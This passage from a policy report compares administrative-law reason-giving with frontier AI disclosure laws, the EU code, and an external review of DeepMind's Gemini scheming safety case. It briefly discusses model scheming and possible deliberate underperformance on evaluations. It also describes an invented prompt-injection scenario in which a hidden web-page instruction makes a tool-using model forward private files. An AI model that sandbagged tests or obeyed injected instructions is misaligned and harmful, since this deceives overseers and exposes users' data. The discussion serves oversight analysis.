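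In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that data can be property if state law protects them as a trade secret. But Monsanto's rights depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted its data. From 1972 to 1978 the government promised by law to keep trade secrets confidential, so Monsanto could seek compensation if EPA broke that promise. After 1978 companies knew what EPA might publish, and they accepted those terms in return for permission to sell their products. The majority also found no taking of data submitted before October 1972, because the government had made no such promise then. Justice O'Connor disagreed about publishing those older data. A government that wants to publish safety studies should therefore say so before it collects them.

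An agency may also have to disclose data because it relied on them. In *Portland Cement v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), manufacturers challenged EPA's limits on dust from new cement plants. EPA had given them the details of its tests only after it adopted the limits, so they could not usefully comment on the tests beforehand. Judge Leventhal wrote for the D.C. Circuit that an agency should not base a rule on crucial data "known only to the agency".

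The D.C. Circuit also applied this rule in *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (2008). The FCC had allowed companies to provide internet access over power lines, which can interfere with amateur radio. It relied on its staff's studies of the interference but published them with parts blacked out. The judges ordered it to release the blacked-out parts because an agency that relies on a study can't choose which parts of it to publish. The deliberative-process privilege, which protects internal advice, did not allow the FCC to withhold the missing parts.

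Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who later wrote the Supreme Court's railway opinion, followed *Portland Cement* as binding precedent but wrote in *American Radio Relay League* that he did not believe it was "consistent with the text of the APA or Vermont Yankee". His reading of the text is reasonable, since the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires an agency to describe its proposal and does not mention data. But the right to comment on a technical rule is of little use without the data, so the Supreme Court would weaken that right considerably if it adopted his view.

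American courts can also use secret evidence without publishing it. Under a protective order, a party shares a document only with people the judge approves, often the opponent's lawyers and outside experts, and the judge can punish anyone who leaks it. A party can file a document under seal, which keeps it from the public but usually not from the other side. EU courts have similar arrangements. In *Hautala*, the members of parliament who wanted Monsanto's studies asked the court to keep parts of their own application from Monsanto, and Monsanto received an edited version.

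### Security secrets

Governments also withhold evidence, and a company may then have to answer an accusation without seeing the evidence for it. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects near a US Navy training site in Oregon. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell, but neither showed the company the evidence against it.

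In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the government had denied Ralls a fair procedure. Judge Henderson, who dissented in the Anthropic case twelve years later, wrote that the company was entitled to notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond, but that the government could keep the classified evidence secret. This right is modest because the classified evidence may contain the real reason for a decision. Still, it lets a company correct simple mistakes and makes officials separate what must stay secret from what they would only prefer not to share. Ralls settled with the government in 2015.

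The government went further in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it gave judges classified evidence that TikTok and its lawyers could not see. Congress had passed a law that would ban the video app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law on the public record alone. Justice Gorsuch, in a separate opinion, welcomed the decision to ignore the secret evidence. The public evidence was enough, so the Court did not rule on whether judges may ever rely on evidence that one side has not seen. This gives a government good reason to publish as much of its case as it can.

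### Degrees of access

The table ranks the ways of sharing sensitive evidence by how much the public sees.

| Form of access | Who sees the evidence | What a challenger can still contest |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone | The data, the methods and the conclusions |
| Redaction with reasons | Everyone, except for marked gaps | The visible evidence, and whether each gap is justified |
| Summary | The authority; everyone else reads a description | Whether the reasoning is coherent and fits other evidence |
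| Opposing lawyers or experts only | People the judge or authority approves | All the evidence, but with little help from the challenger's own staff |
| Inspection by the judge alone | The judge | The law, the procedure and whatever evidence is public |

More openness does not always mean better scrutiny. Two toxicologists with a complete study may find a mistake that thousands of readers of a summary would miss. But they may be unable to publish what they found, in which case other scientists could not check their work.

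Restricting evidence to lawyers can also exclude the people who know the answer. Anthropic's lawyers, for example, might have struggled to rebut the Pentagon's claim about mid-operation shutdowns if they had been barred from discussing it with the company's engineers. Inspection by the judge alone is worse, because the judge hears only one side and has nobody to point out a technical mistake. An authority can reduce these problems by combining methods, such as publishing a summary and giving the full file to experts for both sides.

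### What a developer can withhold

A developer should sort the contents of a deployment justification into commercial secrets, information that would help an attacker, and everything else. Commercial secrets include training methods and customer names. Information that would help an attacker includes prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, detailed answers about making pathogens, and details of how the developer protects the model from theft. The rest includes which tests the developer ran, the scores, the threshold for release, and any formal objections from staff.

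If a commercial secret gets out, the company loses money, and legislators may reasonably decide that the public's interest in safety matters more, as the EU did for pesticides. But requiring all safety-relevant information about AI models to be public would be dangerous, because a working method of defeating a model's safeguards is both highly relevant to safety and useful to criminals. Such methods should be disclosed to approved outside experts but not to the public.

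Some AI laws already let developers redact what they publish. A developer that does so should state whether each redaction covers commercial or hazardous information, and an outside expert should check this, since a company could otherwise pass off an embarrassing result as a dangerous one. If the information is both, as the design of a safety filter may be, the developer should treat it as hazardous.

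The developer should publish everything else, including most of its test methods. EFSA released the glyphosate results without the methods, and a developer could similarly report that a model failed a hacking test without saying how long the testers tried. Readers need to know whether the testers spent an afternoon or a month, and that information would be of little use to an attacker.

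## Frontier AI developers: what the law already requires them to justify in writing

The EU's code of practice and laws in California, New York and Illinois now determine most of what a frontier developer must write down about the risks of a new model. Only the EU code requires the developer to explain why it thinks the risk is acceptable. The American laws mainly require it to publish its safety policy and summarise its tests.

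### The EU model report

The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply, and those that have not signed must show it in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

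Measure 7.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), headed "Reasons for proceeding", contains the duty to give reasons. The developer must justify the remaining risk, state when that justification would fail, and describe how it made the decision to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced it.

The developer chooses its own standard, within limits. For each main type of risk, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one the model has not reached, and explain why using those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out everything the model can do or users get around the safeguards.

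The rules on evidence are stricter than those on the standard. The report must contain all test results relevant to the risks, an account of how the developer ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection stops the developer from showing only reassuring answers. The developer must also keep track of its "key decisions" on risk and show them to the Commission's AI Office on request. This comes close to an administrative record, although the code does not expressly require the developer to record staff objections.

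A developer must update the report when it has reason to think that something has materially undermined the report's justification. One example in the code is giving the model access to more tools. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before the changed model goes on the market.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. So outside critics will mostly not see the best-reasoned documents that the law now requires. If the AI Office finds the reasons weak, it can ask questions and ultimately use the Commission's enforcement powers, but nobody else is entitled to an answer.

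### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

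The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 and added annual audits, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety policy and audits from January 2028 |
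| Trigger | Putting one of the most capable models on the EU market | Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly audit |
| Required content | Reasons for proceeding, test results, samples, safeguards | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | As in California | As in California, plus audit results |
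| Who reads it | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions | The public and an independent auditor |
| Who can object | Nobody has a right to an answer | Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty | The Attorney General can sue; the Act creates no private right to sue | The auditor can report failures |
| Maximum penalty | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |

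The American reporting rules require a developer to summarise its risk assessments and their results, but not to give any reason for releasing a model or to explain why the results were good enough. California and New York do require a developer that materially changes its safety policy to publish a justification within 30 days, and one that redacts a document to describe what kind of information it removed and why. The first requirement resembles the *Fox* rule that an agency must acknowledge and explain a change of policy, except that neither state specifies what an adequate justification would contain.

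New York nearly had a legal standard for when a developer may release a model. The version the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026). The legislature dropped this ban when it replaced the whole article. The governor signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

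The remaining standard is the one each company sets for itself. A large developer must publish a safety policy and can be fined for breaking it. It can also be fined for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. These rules let the Attorney General punish a developer that promised a test and skipped it, but they also give developers a reason to promise little.

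The fines are small. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Only companies with revenue above $500 million can incur it, so the fine for one violation is always less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Critics outside government have even less power, because developers must give the public a way to contact them in every transparency report but have no duty to reply.

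Illinois goes furthest towards checking what developers write, through audits that Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as part of a move from self-reporting to independent verification. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by an expert group convened by California's governor, had recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. California enacted the whistleblower protections but did not make audits compulsory. New York's final law also left audits out (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Developers generally release the same model nationwide, so one state's audit could expose problems that matter in other states too.

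An Illinois auditor assesses whether the developer has complied. If the developer promised in its safety policy to test whether its model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether it ran those tests. The audit may not cover how good the tests were or whether the developer should have released the model.

### Safety cases and an outside review

Some developers have promised to write fuller arguments than these laws require. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety policies, but it argues that most AI safety cases start too late. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and revise it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly tried to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing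 alarming. The paper warns that this can produce "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision the company has already made.

Google DeepMind published a more ambitious safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend). The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests suggested that Gemini had neither.

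*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports a review by six outside reviewers that took about four person-months. They worked almost entirely from public documents: the safety case, the company's safety policy and the model card. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers had no description of the whole system, including its tools and memory, and no log of the hazards the company had identified.

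The reviewers found it hard to tell whether the case supported the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was a research exercise. It covered "internal deployment", but they could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the case, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion.

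The reviewers also disputed the claim that causing severe harm takes exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Nobody in either company was hiding anything. CrowdStrike is a good example because one change did enormous damage after passing ordinary checks. Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm.

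Barrett and colleagues concluded that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini could not match the stealth of top humans on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the same claim about real use. The model might have deliberately underperformed, and the company had not shown otherwise. They added that systems able to cause severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which testing a model from the outside cannot establish.

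An administrative court would not treat all these criticisms alike. An undefined central term and an unidentified deployment are defects in the reasons, and a judge could find them without knowing any machine learning. A court would give the developer considerable latitude on whether tests of a model's behaviour can ever justify deploying it, because that is a scientific dispute. The one-in-a-billion standard might also rule out every powerful model, in which case Google DeepMind could not meet it by giving better reasons.

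The reviewers asked developers to state which decision a safety case supports, which model version and uses it covers, and what evidence would overturn its conclusion. Developers should supply the full design of each test, including how they chose the pass mark. If they must keep something confidential, they should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. They should also answer the reviewers' challenges and supply what is missing.

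Nothing required Google DeepMind to do any of this. The reviewers called its case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a model, and they worried that published criticism might discourage other developers from sharing their own. This is a weakness of voluntary disclosure, because a company that explains its decisions more fully gives critics more to examine.

### Reasons from online platforms

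The EU already requires private companies to give reasons on a very large scale. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a company that hosts content must send the user a statement of reasons if it removes or hides a post, stops payments for it, or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks the company's rules. The statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible" and must give the facts the company relied on, identify the law or rule, explain how the content broke it, disclose any use of automated tools, and list the ways to appeal.

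Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide complaints using software alone. Under Article 21, a user can take the dispute to an independent body certified by national authorities. The body's decision does not bind the platform, and the user can still go to court.

Platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database that the Commission opened in September 2023. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed the 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent and that X's data was the worst. Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that transparency had improved somewhat,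 but that the database's design left platforms much discretion over what they disclosed.

Platforms submit more than three million statements a day, too many to write by hand, so formulaic reasons are unsurprising. The database also leaves out the posts, so a researcher can count how often a platform cites a rule but usually can't check whether the rule fitted the post.

Users who challenge their own cases have had more success. In 2024 an Amsterdam court held that X had breached Article 17 by restricting the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without properly explaining why. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, reported in 2025 that it had overturned the platform's decision in more than three-quarters of about 1,500 cases. Users won some of these by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the figure does not show that platforms are wrong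 three-quarters of the time.

A frontier developer releases only a few important models a year, so it has no excuse for writing its reasons from a template. But the platform rules work best when the reasons go to a particular person who knows the facts and wants the decision changed. A social media user can see that a cited rule has nothing to do with her post. Hardly anyone outside the developer knows enough about a new model to notice when the stated reasons don't fit it, so evaluators and auditors matter more for AI than for social media.

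### Objections to making companies explain themselves

Some people object in principle to applying administrative law to companies. An agency exercises power lent by a legislature, so it must show that it used that power for the right purpose. A company that releases a model is selling its own product, and anyone the product hurts can sue.

Legislators can impose a duty to give reasons on private firms, as the Digital Services Act does, and pesticide makers have long had to prove their products safe before selling them. The justification is the firm's effect on other people, and it is strong for a model that could contribute to fifty deaths, because the victims may never have used the model and a lawsuit comes too late for them. The objection that developers are private firms has more force against some remedies than others. A judge who repeatedly sent a release decision back for better reasons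 would be helping to run the company, whereas a regulator that fined it for an inadequate report would not.

A related objection is that directors are better than officials or judges at making business decisions. American company law largely accepts this. Under the business judgment rule, courts normally do not second-guess directors who made an informed decision in good faith. But the rule mainly protects directors from their own shareholders, and it does not stop a legislature from requiring a company to explain itself to the public. Its protection against shareholders is also limited. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had allegedly made no effort to set up a system for overseeing food safety.

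In the United States, the most serious obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are lenient when a law makes a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, but much stricter when it makes the business express an opinion.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that California probably acted unconstitutionally in requiring social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they dealt with such content. The court reasoned that the reports went beyond facts about a product because companies had to give opinions on controversial subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce the requirement. A few weeks before the *X Corp.* ruling, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same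 court blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports on how their services might harm children, because it made businesses give opinions about potential harm and pushed them to censor lawful content on the state's behalf.

These rulings threaten a duty to justify a release more than a duty to report test results. A test result such as "the model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks" is a fact, while the EU code's reasons for proceeding consist largely of opinions such as "the remaining risk is acceptable." An American law that copied Measure 7.2 would therefore be easier to attack than the present state laws, although even these require developers to describe how they decide what counts as a dangerous capability.

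States have good grounds for distinguishing these cases. The reports in *X Corp.* concerned political and social speech, and those in *NetChoice* concerned content that children might see. A report on whether a model can help make a nerve agent concerns the physical danger of the company's own product, which is much closer to the safety information that drug and chemical makers already give regulators. A state could also reduce the legal risk by requiring developers to file their reasons confidentially, but then the public would not see those reasons.

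No court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. At the end of 2025, xAI challenged a different California law, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing among other things that it compelled speech. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in California but not those in New York or Illinois, so courts could reach different conclusions about the three laws.

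### An invented release statement

In this invented example, a developer publishes the following justification for a new model: "Our policy requires the safeguards to stop at least 95 of 100 attacks. They stopped 97. The remaining risk is therefore acceptable." The testers attacked the model only through a chat window, but the product also lets it browse the web, run code and send email. The statement does not discuss releasing the model first to a small group of vetted customers.

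No American court would apply the airbag decision to a private company, but its four grounds are a useful way to examine the statement.

The first ground is reliance on a factor that the legislature did not intend to be considered. The statement mentions only safety, so it shows no improper factor on its face. Internal messages might show that managers approved the release because a competitor was about to launch. That would matter if a statute limited the decision to questions of risk, but the three state laws do not limit it that way.

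The statement fails on the second ground because it omits an important aspect of the problem. An attacker can get a chatbot to write something harmful. If the model can also browse and send email, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page and get the model to forward a user's private files. The test did not include such attacks, and the statement does not explain why the result from the chat test should apply to them.

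The failure to discuss a staged release is harder to judge. NHTSA had to discuss airbags because its own standard already allowed them. The developer's omission is just as serious if its safety policy lists staged release as an option or if it used one for its previous model. Otherwise, a court might excuse the omission. But a developer that has signed the EU code would find it hard to claim it hadn't thought of staged release, because the code gives staged access as an example of a safeguard.

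The third ground is an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A score of 97 exceeds 95, so the statement is accurate about the test, but it is weaker as a claim about the future. Safeguards that stop only 93 per cent of attacks in the long run would still score 95 or more in about three such tests out of ten. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 3 per cent chance of success, someone who makes 50 attempts has a 78 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. None of this contradicts the score, but the developer needs a further argument to show that 97 is "acceptable", such as evidence that it would detect and ban anyone who made 50 attempts.

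The fourth ground, an explanation too implausible to reflect a difference of view or expertise, probably does not apply. An engineer could reasonably believe that a filter that blocks harmful requests in chat would also block most of them when the model uses tools, but the developer has not said so or tested it.

An agency that had written this statement would probably lose just because it ran the attacks without the tools. It could fix the mistake fairly easily by repeating the attacks with the tools switched on, or by approving only the chat version until it had done so.

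Under the AI laws, the same omission has different consequences. The European Commission's code requires the developer to consider how people will use the model and which tools it will have, so the AI Office could demand a better report. In California or New York, the developer has summarised its assessment and given the result, which is most of what the law requires. The Attorney General could act if the company's policy promised tests with tools, or if "stopped 97" misled readers because the company did not say it had tested only chat. From 2028, an Illinois auditor might discover that the company had not run the tests it promised. If the policy never mentioned tools and the statement added the words "in chat", the developer would probably have complied with all three state laws.

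## What the cases share, where they differ, and what giving reasons has been shown to do

The table compares the main decisions described so far. The last row is a developer's safety case, which outside experts reviewed without any legal power over it.

| Decision | Who decided | Who challenged it | What the reviewer saw | How closely it looked | Flaw found | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
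| Airbag withdrawal | NHTSA | Insurers | The agency's record | Closely | No discussion of an airbag-only rule | A new passive-restraint rule |
| Census question | Commerce Secretary | States, cities and community groups | The record, internal papers and testimony | Lightly on the evidence, closely on honesty | A contrived reason | The government gave up the question |
| Anthropic, California | Secretary of War | Anthropic | A thin record, sworn evidence and an email | Closely | No technical basis; no study of milder measures | The judge cancelled the designation |
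| Anthropic, Washington | Secretary of War | Anthropic | Overlapping evidence | Lightly | None | The designation stood; Anthropic sought a rehearing |
| Leaded petrol | EPA | Refiners and additive makers | A 10,000-page record | Closely, but with tolerance for uncertainty | None | The limits stood |
| Benzene | OSHA | Industry | The agency's record | Closely | No finding of significant risk | The same limit in 1987, with estimates |
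| Asbestos | EPA | Industry | A 45,000-page record | Very closely | No proper comparison with milder measures | No further ban until 2024 |
| Greenhouse gas petition | EPA | States, cities and campaign groups | The written refusal | Lightly on policy, closely on law | Reasons the statute did not allow | A finding of danger in 2009, which EPA repealed in 2026 |
| Utah railway | Surface Transportation Board | A county and environmental groups | A 3,600-page impact statement | Lightly | None in the Supreme Court | The Supreme Court reversed the ruling against the railway |
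| Virginiamycin | Council of the EU | Pfizer | Scientific opinions and studies | Closely on procedure, lightly on science | None | The ban stood |
| Titanium dioxide | European Commission | Manufacturers and users | An expert committee's opinion | Closely on procedure, lightly on science | No sign that the committee considered clumping | The classification fell |
| Electricity cable | ACER | Aquind | ACER's file and expert evidence | Too lightly, in the appeal board | The board looked only for manifest error | Brexit intervened; no exemption |
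| Benpat tests | ECHA | Two manufacturers | The scientific evidence, before a technical board | Closely | No showing that the sediment test would work | The board cancelled that test |
| Glyphosate studies | EFSA | Four members of parliament and a Brussels resident | EFSA's refusals | Closely, on a point of law | A wrong reading of the disclosure rule | Publication by default for later applications |
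| Gemini safety case | Google DeepMind | Nobody had a right to | Mostly public documents | Closely | Undefined terms; weak evidence about real use | No duty to respond |

Agencies win far more often than the table suggests. The table lists leading cases, and a case often becomes a leading case because the agency lost. In the three decades or so after 1982, agencies won 92 per cent of the sixty-four arbitrariness challenges that the Supreme Court decided on the merits.

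Decision-makers in the table lost more often because they had skipped something than because they had picked the wrong side in a scientific dispute. EPA, on lead, and the Council, on virginiamycin, both acted on incomplete science and won after working through the objections. The main exception is the foam insulation ban, where the judges rejected the cancer estimate itself. The usual pattern means that a bad scientific judgment may survive if the agency explains it well.

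The two Anthropic rulings suggest that the standard of review mattered too. Barnett and Walker, in *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), examined 1,558 agency interpretations of statutes that federal appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. Agencies won nearly 25 percentage points more often when the court applied *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court has since abolished. But judges may have applied it mainly where they already agreed with the agency. *Deference Realities* (2026), a study of litigation since 1875, cautions that the law on deference may make no difference to who wins.

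What happened after a decision-maker lost in court depended largely on whether it still wanted the same result and had time to try again. The SEC and OSHA met both conditions and repeated their decisions with better reasons. Commerce ran out of time before the census.

### Judges' politics and agencies' losses

Hard-look review is supposed to discipline agencies whatever the judge thinks of their policies. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The Real World of Arbitrariness Review*, tested this on appeals court decisions from 1996 to 2006 about EPA and the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions. They classed an agency decision as liberal if a company had challenged it, and as conservative if a union or public interest group had. They then read the cases, corrected misfits and dropped doubtful ones. Sunstein and Miles (2008), in *Depoliticizing Administrative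 Law*, summarise how often judges voted to uphold each kind of decision:

| President who appointed the judge | Liberal decisions | Conservative decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 71% | 56% |
| Republican | 58% | 72% |

The gap widened to 23 points on panels with three Democratic appointees and 28 points on panels with three Republican appointees. It narrowed greatly on mixed panels, perhaps because a judge appointed by the other party raised objections that like-minded judges would have missed.

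Politics influenced the outcomes of these cases but didn't determine them, since both groups upheld more than half of the decisions they might have been expected to dislike. Sunstein and Miles accept that one group might have been applying the law correctly while the other was biased, but point out that this can't excuse both. The cases are also a selected sample, because people rarely sue without some chance of winning and agencies may settle when they expect a hostile court.

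Miles and Sunstein suggest that courts should perhaps soften hard-look review. Strauss (2008) replied that such review may be where an inevitable problem appears rather than its cause. Mixed panels seem a better remedy, because softer review would also protect careless agencies. In the Anthropic case, Judge Lin was appointed by a Democratic president, while the D.C. Circuit panel had three Republican appointees, one of whom dissented. That fits the pattern, but it is only one dispute. The coding is also crude, since it would initially count the Pentagon's designation as liberal because a company challenged it.

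*Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021) found that agencies under the first Trump administration won 23 per cent of challenges in court, compared with about 70 per cent under earlier administrations. Even Republican-appointed judges ruled for them much less often than the historical norm. Brookings' *Trump's deregulatory efforts keep losing in court* had earlier put the win rate at 5 per cent, but it covered only 19 challenges and warned that opponents had probably chosen to challenge the weakest actions.

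The 23 per cent figure reflects more than bad reasons. The largest group of losses came from agencies exceeding their statutory powers. Others came from skipping public comment or repealing a rule without accounting for the benefits the public would lose. The comparison with earlier administrations is also imperfect. According to Bloomberg Law, the study included trial courts and counted a policy as a loss if the agency withdrew it after someone sued, whereas the 2017 study of 1,558 interpretations covered only appeals courts.

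The second Trump administration has also lost often. The Washington Times (2025) reported in July that district judges had ruled against the president's position 75 per cent of the time. *In First Year, Trump Lost Most Cases But Often Won Appeals* (Bayles, 2026) reviewed more than 400 lawsuits from the administration's first year and found that it lost nearly twice as often as it won, but did better when it appealed. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted 52 cases in which courts had found arbitrary and capricious conduct by mid-September 2025, and 68 by 20 November. Calculating a loss rate from these counts would also require knowing how many such claims failed.

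According to Just Security's *Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook*, agencies now consistently defend repealing rules by arguing that they never had the power to adopt them. EPA's repeal of its greenhouse gas finding is one example.

### What agencies do after a remand

In *To the Chevron Station* (1990), Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott followed cases that appeals courts had sent back to agencies and found that challengers eventually obtained major changes in roughly 40 per cent of them. They note that much of administrative law assumes a court ruling controls what the agency does next, and they questioned that assumption.

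If agencies lose about 30 per cent of challenges and make major changes after 40 per cent of those losses, about one challenge in eight leads to a major change. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different periods and sets of cases. It also omits decisions that agencies improved or abandoned because they expected a lawsuit, and that effect may be larger.

William Jordan studied 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, he concluded that review "did not significantly impede agencies in the pursuit of their policy goals". This suggests that courts neither paralyse regulators nor often change their minds. His conclusion is compatible with the 40 per cent figure, because an agency can make a large concession and still get most of what it wanted.

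Better reasons can be useful even when the decision stays the same. *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* argues that the duty to explain also makes officials answerable to voters. If Ross had given his real reason for wanting the citizenship question, people could at least have argued about it.

### Whether review slows agencies down

In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity published the best-known account of "ossification", the theory that rulemaking has become so burdensome that agencies can no longer regulate properly. He blamed Congress, the White House and the courts, but mainly the courts' hard-look review, which forces agencies into a "Herculean effort" to build a record that judges will accept. He expected agencies to delay or abandon rules, never propose them, or use less suitable methods instead.

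The history of NHTSA, the car safety agency, supports him. In research summarised by Yackee and Yackee, Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found that the agency lost six of its twelve court cases about rules but only one about recalling defective cars. It retreated from writing rules and relied almost entirely on recalls, which begin after unsafe cars are on the road.

Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, tested the theory on the Department of the Interior, which regulates endangered species, national parks, grazing and other matters. They collected 2,792 proposed rules from 1950 to 1990 and compared the years before and after the mid-1970s, when ossification supposedly began. Average yearly output rose by more than half, but individual rules took longer:

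| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Rules finished within about 200 days of the proposal | 80% | 40% |
| Rules finished within a year | 90% | 65% |

Yackee and Yackee argue that this was slower but not too slow. Even in the later period, the department finished about 90 per cent of rules within two years, and less than 1 per cent of all rules in the study took five years or more. Some of the extra time may have gone into better explanations, because the average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 to 3,206 words.

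These studies measure time from when the agency publishes a proposal, so they miss the months or years spent preparing it. They also cannot count rules that agencies were too discouraged to propose. A comparison of two periods cannot separate the effect of courts from that of White House review or new statutes.

The average also hides the slower rules, which are the most relevant here. In the later period, the Fish and Wildlife Service finished less than 60 per cent of its endangered species rules within a year, compared with nearly all its other rules. A rule on dangerous AI models would probably be more like the endangered species rules, which often involve complex science and political conflict.

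Richard Pierce, another law professor, replied in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that people who know individual agencies well overwhelmingly regard ossification as a serious problem. Their experience deserves weight, though people tend to remember a rule that took a decade better than the many that were finished without much delay.

Broader studies have not found a general breakdown in rulemaking. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints might speed rules up at first, though the effect could reverse as a proposal aged. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders and found that state agencies still issue many rules. This evidence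 makes it hard to argue that courts have brought regulation to a halt, but it is much less informative about whether they delay or discourage the few rules that powerful companies oppose most.

### Whether expecting to explain a decision improves it

Psychologists have tested this more directly than lawyers have. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some participants that they will have to justify their judgment to someone, and compare them with participants who expect to remain anonymous. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think more carefully, and that careful thought does not always produce better judgments.

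Timing is one of the main conditions. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, participants read evidence from a criminal case, and most gave too much weight to what they read first. Those who learned before reading that they would have to explain their verdict avoided this mistake, while those who learned afterwards did not. Lerner and Tetlock also found that people who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it instead of reconsidering it.

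People who have to justify their decisions think most self-critically when their audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, is interested in how they decided, and has views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to move towards them. Accountability can also make some errors worse. For example, people may give more weight to irrelevant information because they want to appear thorough.

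Later work complicates the advice to judge the process. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty* (2017), Chang, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. People who had to answer for their accuracy made better forecasts than people who had to answer for their reasoning, although the second group shared more useful knowledge with others.

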